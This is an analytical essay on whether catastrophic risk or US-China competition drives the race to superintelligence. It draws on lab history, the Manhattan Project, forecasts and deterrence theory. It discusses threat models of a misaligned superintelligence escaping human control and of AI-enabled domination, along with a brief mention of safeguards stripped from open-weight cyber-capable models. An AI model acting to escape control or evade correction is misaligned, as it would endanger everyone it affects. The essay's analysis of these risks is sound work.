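# What drives the race to build superintelligence: catastrophic risk or national competition

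## The two questions and who is in the race

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet. A few American companies are trying to, Chinese developers are some months behind them, and both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power. Some observers think the most important issue is the danger of catastrophe, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten everyone, whichever country built it. Others think it is the rivalry between states, because the first country to build superintelligence might be able to dominate the rest.

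### The causal question and the policy question

The disagreement is harder to settle because people conflate two questions. The causal question is which motives and incentives drive the people building superintelligence. Obvious candidates include profit and the fear that a rival company or country will build it first. The policy question is which consideration should determine what governments do.

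People can think one thing drives the race and want policy to focus on another. An official in Washington may believe that fear of China keeps the American labs working at full speed, and that they would slow down without it. The same official may think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be far worse than a Chinese lead, and so want policy to focus on the danger of losing control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes a similar position. It predicts that the prospect of global dominance will push the United States and China into intense competition, but concludes that Washington should put AI safety first and avoid provoking a race. Someone else may think that profit explains nearly everything the labs do, but that governments should still make staying ahead of China their first aim.

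Knowing what drives the race helps show which policies would work. If commercial competition drives the labs, a treaty with Beijing leaves that competition in place. If fear of Beijing drives them, a purely American limit on the pace of AI development may not survive the first impressive Chinese model. The motives can also shift over time. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz names the promise of great profits as a major motive behind the growth of AI research, and finds that the case for racing to secure America's place in the future became prominent only in 2024.

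### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable person. Definitions vary, and Rendall and colleagues require AGI to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence would far exceed either standard, and they suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs.

The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI, which then continues the research. If each round comes faster than the last, researchers call the result an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much in the world.

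Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or society intend. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects. A misaligned system doesn't always lead to loss of control or existential catastrophe, because people can repair it if they can still switch it off, and they might regain control after losing it for a while. People who hold the catastrophic view fear that alignment will fail in a system too capable for anyone to stop.

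The rivalry view relies instead on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean the ability to achieve "complete world domination". That is a very high standard. As Mateusz points out, the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will in any of them. Mateusz also notes that one can doubt that AI will give any state a decisive advantage and still expect AI to cause a catastrophe. A system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reliably secure victory for the country that built it.

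### The racers

Three American developers lead the race: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI also spend heavily on their own models, but *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among the first three.

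More companies are competing on China's side. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. The technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families, and so do smaller firms such as MiniMax and StepFun. Even the food-delivery company Meituan released a competitive model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul counts dozens of such developers and sees their number as a strength, since China would stay in the race even if one or two failed. Gul also thinks American labs are making long-shot attempts at AGI, while Chinese firms care more about practical uses and spreading the technology through the economy.

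The US and Chinese governments are also involved. Washington uses export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them to other countries, while Beijing helps fund its developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers carry heavy losses. These policies do not establish whether either government is itself racing to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on doing so.

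### The size of the American lead

The American lead is usually measured by how many months a Chinese model takes to match what an American model could already do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into an index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. In data that run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

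Estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today (2026) reported that a Chinese model released in April 2026 performed at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months.

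Some measures make the gap look smaller. Epoch AI (2026) found that since January the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by only four months on average. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this lag roughly approximates the national gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But a difference in scores does not convert into months, because on a test that every leading model nearly aces, a much older model may score only a few points lower.

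In late October, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reported the new scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version of the index. 祁 thinks the revised index is fairer because what counts now is whether a model can work alone for long stretches on hard problems. That seems right, and it suggests that the older tests overstated the ability of the trailing models.

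The lead may also be growing. Chinese developers have partly relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and American companies have become better at blocking it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), these safeguards have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that computing power. The sources are anonymous insiders, who may have reasons to exaggerate or understate the damage. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

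The House committees seem to contradict this. Their report warns that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Their main example is a Z.ai model. According to an American developer, it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only a month shorter than the assumed lead. It is more worrying that Z.ai published the model's weights. A five-month lead gives little protection if anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can then strip out the safeguards and use the same capability.

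Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in released, general-purpose models as of December 2026, though the lead is shorter in some fields. This estimate leaves out models that developers have not released. It may also be the wrong number for decisions about pacing, which some company leaders called for in 2026. Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that such decisions require knowing what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, since the progress that comes from the United States would slow when American progress did.

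### Forecasts and urgency

Six to nine months matters a great deal if the decisive period takes about that long, though it would hardly matter in a technology that took decades to mature.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters count a "superhuman AI researcher" as having arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They all think this will more likely than not happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Only three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even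 odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They changed their minds mainly because of one report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then extended several trends. Projecting the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher between July and September 2027, while projecting from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their fuller model, which lets automation feed back into the pace of research, gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7 figure alone,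 and a later date when they also fit it to a smaller speed-up in May.

This relies heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reports may be too optimistic. They also could not determine why their earlier model had missed the acceleration.

Other forecasters expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that, within a cost limit, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Definitions explain little of the difference between the forecasts, since an AI better than top experts at virtually everything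 would presumably meet that one. Timing explains some of it, because the panel answered in the spring, before METR's report, and the rest is real disagreement. The policy question does not have to wait until that disagreement is resolved, because even a one-in-three chance of such systems within about a year, the low end of the AI Futures range, would make it urgent.

### Whether "race" is the right word

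Unlike a race, ordinary technological competition has no finish line and no prize for whoever crosses it first. Countries trade the lead, latecomers copy them, and no one wins outright, as with electricity.

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen finds the race metaphor unsatisfactory and draws on Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology. Wang doubts that reaching superintelligence first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. If American labs reached it, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, and unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States could not keep its monopoly, just as it did not keep one over the atomic bomb. Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes electricity supply, manufacturing and getting companies to use the technology. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first mattered enormously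 in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. So "race" fits only if AI turns out to be a greater weapon than the bomb and the two countries are already in a struggle like that of 1939 to 1945.

Wang's argument depends on how fast AI progresses. A follower six months behind is close if progress is steady, but far behind if recursive self-improvement packs years of progress into those six months. Theft could narrow the gap. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself.

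A finish line is not enough to make racing the right policy. Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to assert as one: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can build such an AI soon enough, and that racing remains its best bet even after China reacts. Much less has to be true to explain why people race, because they will race if they merely believe there is a finish line.

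Even if the line exists and the United States crosses it first, with a system it can control, China could keep building. A Chinese system able to disrupt American nuclear command even a small fraction of the time would be a grave threat, even if the American system were better. To be secure, the United States would have to keep China below certain capabilities and verify that it had stopped. China has the same interest in containing the United States. Persuading either country to yield might take an overwhelming lead, far more than a few months, and methods for confirming that another country is not building AGI remain badly underdeveloped. An agreement to stop before anyone built AGI would need the same methods.

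## How fear of catastrophe leads people to build first

Without such an agreement, people who fear superintelligence have to choose between staying out of the race and joining it. Several of those who did most to start the race chose to join, and gave their fear as a reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. Whether it ends in catastrophe depends on how carefully the builder works.
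3. We are more careful than the others who might build it.
4. So the world is safer if we build it first.

The "better us than them" argument can persuade people who don't care about profit or which country leads, and it draws some of those most worried about catastrophe into the race.

### What has to be true

The prospect that someone else will eventually build superintelligence justifies a new lab's entry only if that entry makes little difference to when the others get there. If it brings the technology forward by five years, the world loses five years of safety research. It is most plausible that a new lab would make little difference when there are already many builders. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But only a handful of companies have reached the frontier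 since, and one more or one fewer could affect the timing a good deal.

The argument for building first also depends on care making a large difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the view that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. But a careful lab may fail just as a careless one would if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and a careless lab will probably succeed too if alignment is easy. The argument is strongest if alignment is too hard for a careless developer but manageable for a careful one in a hurry.

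Some people also want to build first because they believe their own lab is more careful than its rivals. Every lab can believe this, but they can't all be right. Even a lab that is right at the start has to stay careful under competition, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety. Labs willing to skip precautions may therefore finish first, and a careful lab that wants to beat them will be tempted to skip some too.

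Finally, finishing first has to make a lasting difference, but a careless lab that loses the race can keep building, just as a losing country can. Amodei answers that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. That may be right, but it is a further assumption.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a careless lab would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful lab a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that only the first superintelligence matters, and that the careful lab would have a one-in-three chance of building it if it joined the race. Because its carefulness would help only if it won, joining would lower the total risk from 20 percent to about 16.7 percent, if nothing else changed. But the extra competition could make everyone hurry, which would add risk whichever lab won. If hurrying added more than about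 3.3 percentage points, the world would be safer if the careful lab stayed out.

### The atomic bomb

Physicists made a similar argument in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré who feared a Nazi atomic bomb, worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Roosevelt, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reprints in full. The letter was tentative. Einstein asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action", and thought that a bomb might destroy a whole port but could be too heavy for an aircraft. He ended with the evidence about Germany, which had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The son of a senior German official also had ties to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

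The fear was reasonable at the time. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, judges that the two countries were in similar positions until 1942. American fears peaked that summer, just as the Americans moved from research to trying to build a bomb. In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had drawn the same conclusions. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but self-serving, since it supported the faster programme that Compton wanted.

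The Germans had drawn the opposite conclusion. They knew a bomb was possible, but thought it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project would probably fail. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme like the American Manhattan Project.

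The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, and told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but that the United States could not rely on this while any definite possibility remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing that race in the past tense. In November the scientific head of an Allied mission to inspect captured German sites found that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one soon. Groves still wanted more confirmation. Intelligence could hardly ever have met his standard, because proving that a secret project does not exist is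 so difficult. Wellerstein observes that the idea of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify almost anything.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down when its original reason, the fear of a German atomic bomb, disappeared. Its target became Japan, which had no atomic bomb to deter. Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had already told him in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

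Rivalry with the Soviet Union also became a motive, though it is harder to say when. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was appalled, because the Soviets were allies and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. He asked to leave late in 1944, once it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

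Rotblat's story is a little too neat. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, notes that Rotblat first told it publicly in 1985, and that the biographer Andrew Brown thinks the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over foreign scientists in their delegation, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Wellerstein finds the remark about the Soviets plausible but almost "too perfect". Groves kept the project's secrets from the Soviets from early on, but he also kept them from nearly every other country.

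The evidence that the bomb was already aimed at the Soviet Union in 1944 is thin. It is much clearer that its purpose later shifted from Germany to the Soviet Union. As the fear of Germany faded, many of the project's scientists began to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002). An arms race did follow. A plan for international control of atomic energy failed, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and deterring Moscow became the main purpose of the American arsenal. Einstein later said that he would "never have lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

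Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had joined out of fear of Germany didn't leave too. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. AI companies can see and test one another's products, so they are much less likely than the Manhattan Project to be racing a rival that doesn't exist. The two technologies also differ in the danger they pose to their builders. An American bomb could have deterred a German one, and it posed little danger to Americans while in storage. A misaligned superintelligence would endanger its own builders too, so building it first is worth less than building the bomb first, unless the winner can control it.

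### DeepMind and OpenAI

When people applied this argument to AI, the rival they feared was a company, DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and it pursued AGI when few others took the idea seriously. Google bought it in 2014. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century, but that doesn't show that the founders started DeepMind to get ahead of someone more reckless, and they had few rivals to fear. DeepMind played a bigger part in this history by frightening other people into starting their own companies. Tom's Hardware says DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for the founding of OpenAI.

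Emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman support this. On May 25, 2015, Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

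Altman didn't explain why Google would be the wrong company to build it, but a message he wrote that June suggests a reason. In it, he called a future in which AI empowers individuals, with its power widely distributed, the one that "seems the safest". Musk was blunter in 2016, complaining of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". They feared, at least partly, that the wrong people would control a working AGI, so the case for building first was partly about who would lead from the beginning. That catastrophe is different from an AGI that nobody controls, because better engineering might prevent a loss of control but wouldn't stop a dictator.

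The founders soon used the same argument against each other. In September 2017, during negotiations over a new corporate structure, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. They told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement either, and admitted that the prospect of financial returns had driven their own decisions. Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they made a firm commitment to stay.

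Less than two years after OpenAI's launch, its founders could not agree on which of them could safely control AGI. This seriously weakens the argument that careful people should build it first, which depends on knowing who those people are. Musk left a few years after co-founding the company and later started a rival, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he had wanted OpenAI to counter Google's dominance in AI.

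### Anthropic

Amodei led research at OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. In the November 2026 essay, Amodei describes entering AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, soon seeing serious risks as well, and being unsure whether to work in the field at all. Amodei's answer was to start a company that would build AI carefully and so make the whole industry safer than it would have been without Anthropic. This is a chief executive's account, written years later during a public argument about whether the company should exist, but it fits Amodei's record, which includes work on AI safety as early as 2016.

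Anthropic's employees also say publicly that they fear the technology. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by confirming that people at the company do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, as saying that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Fortune (2026) noted that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

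Hubinger's number is not extreme for the field. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10 percent, and the average was between 15 and 20 percent. These are judgements, and nobody can reliably calculate the true figure, but they make it hard to dismiss the fear as marketing. They are weaker evidence of why people stay, since a researcher can fear superintelligence and still stay mainly for the science or the salary, as many of Rotblat's colleagues did.

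Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, and is "not clearly on track" to have one. This is a problem for the "better us than them" argument, because a company can be more careful than all its rivals and still not be careful enough. If none of them can build superintelligence safely, it matters much less which one builds it first.

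### The cost of another competitor

Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 to beat Google, and people who left OpenAI later founded Anthropic and xAI. Three of these four companies now lead the American race. Google would surely have kept working on AI without the others, but it would have had fewer rivals and less reason to hurry.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism, conceding that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. He still thinks the record supports the strategy, and says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

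Anthropic's safety policy shows how an argument for joining the race becomes a reason to stay in it. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, confirms that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Some of its commitments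 now apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Taken on its own, a policy of stopping only when rivals do is sensible, because a pause by one company might well achieve little. But a careful winner would be better than a careless one largely because it would be willing to stop, and a company with this policy has given up much of that willingness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

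### The race to the top

Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic changes how its competitors behave. The "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the best researchers. If this works well enough, Anthropic lowers the risk even if it never finishes first.

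Recruitment is Amodei's main example. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited were attracted by some responsible practice. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei has a strong reason to believe it, and a company can show interest in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to show that they fit Anthropic's culture may praise a practice they don't much care about, which would give the rival a false impression of what matters to recruits.

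The spread of safety policies provides better evidence. In a February review of its own record, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. Some companies also added filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic probably deserves some, but not all, of the credit. The British government was pressing the leading companies to publish safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its international AI summit, so some of them might have done so anyway.

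According to the same review, Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Governments moved slowly and gave more weight to competitiveness. Anthropic also concluded that it might be impossible for one company alone to put in place some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable systems. The race to the top has therefore worked much better for measures that a company can adopt while still competing than for those that would make it less competitive, such as stopping development.

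Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top. If even the best practices in the industry are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the second race doesn't make up for the first. Amodei also concedes that a company can improve its rivals' practices without being in the lead, though less powerfully. The case for leading therefore depends largely on how much influence Anthropic would lose by staying a step behind and how much doing so would slow the field, and nobody has measured either.

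The argument is more convincing for a company already at the frontier in 2026 than it was for a new one in 2015. With several strong American labs and Chinese developers months behind them, one company's withdrawal would make less difference now. But the field is crowded partly because earlier founders acted on the same argument when it was weaker. Each decision to join or stay can look reasonable even though the decisions collectively increase the danger, which is one reason Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down together.

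The rival has changed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the danger of not building is that AI ends up "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and the November essay rules out a pause partly for that reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a moral case for racing another country has to assume that one's own victory would be much better for the world. That could be true because one's own country would build AI more safely or because it has a better political system. Someone who fears a Chinese victory on political grounds would want to win even if Chinese engineers were as careful as American ones. Fear of catastrophe and national rivalry then both favor building first, and it is hard to tell from a company's conduct which of them is driving it.

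## How rivalry between states leads to a race

Two governments can end up racing to build superintelligence even if each only wants to be safe from the other. Suppose American leaders believe that the first country to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They can't tell exactly how far China has got, and misjudging it could mean losing their independence, so they assume the worst and speed up. They pay for more computing power, avoid imposing new safety rules on their companies and restrict chip sales to China. Chinese leaders now see a stronger rival that is trying to hold them back. They can't be sure that the Americans only want to protect themselves, so they speed up too. American intelligence then reports faster Chinese progress, which seems to confirm the Americans' original fear.

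In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even if no government is aggressive or lies about its aims.

The problem is much older than AI, but AI makes it worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often the same thing. A government therefore can't reassure its rival by building only civilian AI.

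In the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivals in a hurry cut corners. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which a security dilemma discourages. A country may frighten its rival by revealing that it is far ahead, or invite pressure by revealing that it is far behind.

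Fear of falling behind can outweigh even a serious risk of catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government on the verge of building superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, but also a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which would lead either to a loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. A government that puts its own survival first regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, so it builds superintelligence because that carries the lower risk.

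That decision depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. Holding back would then carry a 2 percent risk of losing control and an 18 percent risk of Chinese dominance, while building would carry a 10 percent risk of losing control. Holding back would be better if losing control were more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Anyone who expects a loss of control to end in human extinction would probably consider it much worse than that. Arthur Compton, who had warned in 1942 that the Germans might get the bomb first, made a similar judgement about the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of humanity.

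### What would make the advantage decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. His main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the coalition's was, and a few months might be enough if AI research accelerates fast enough.

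For this to work against China, recursive self-improvement would have to widen the gap faster than China could close it. The leader would also have to turn its research into working weapons, which takes factories and training, before China caught up or attacked. And China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so the leader would have to prevent retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, because better sensors might find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

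Hacking might be faster, since software doesn't need factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down the armed forces of a country without superintelligence. But the political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that disabling a nuclear state's command systems would disarm it only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems came back.

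An advantage can also be enormous without being decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly" that would leave every rival at one state's mercy, but also lesser weapons, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure but would leave its nuclear deterrent intact. The prospect of such weapons is a good reason not to fall far behind, but a much weaker reason to risk catastrophe to finish first, because the loser would survive and might catch up.

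### Why the winner's nationality might matter

If one state gained a decisive advantage, it could matter a great deal which one it was, even if Americans are no wiser or kinder than anyone else. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or stage a coup. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. It could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, while armed drones followed every citizen. Aschenbrenner expects robotic police, near-perfect lie detection and an army that always obeys. A dictatorship with these tools might never be overthrown from within, and if it also dominated every other country, no foreign power could bring it down.

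A permanent world dictatorship could cost humanity most of its future prospects, so it would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The argument for an American victory is therefore partly an argument for preventing catastrophe. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can experiment and correct its errors, whereas a permanent dictatorship would keep its ruler's errors.

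Amodei lists the groups most likely to misuse AI in this way and puts the Chinese Communist Party first. China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. He also fears a stalemate in which several autocracies, each with its own powerful AI, oppress their populations indefinitely. That fear is a weaker reason to race than it seems, because if the United States won but did not dominate China, the Party would still rule at home with whatever AI it had built.

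*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds Amodei's reasoning strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the ones most likely to suffer from the Party's AI. A government can repress its own citizens without planning to conquer other countries. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he doesn't want their freedom to depend on its restraint.

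That is a reasonable thing to want, but the same concern applies to any state with a decisive advantage, including the United States. The argument for racing depends on how much more likely a Chinese victory would be to end in lasting tyranny than an American one. A large difference could justify running considerable risks to win, but if the difference is small, a race that raises the chance of losing control of superintelligence is hard to defend on these grounds.

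### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let a state conquer a well-armed nuclear rival. Nuclear weapons allow a weak country to destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome this protection, an attacker would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a nearly perfect defence.

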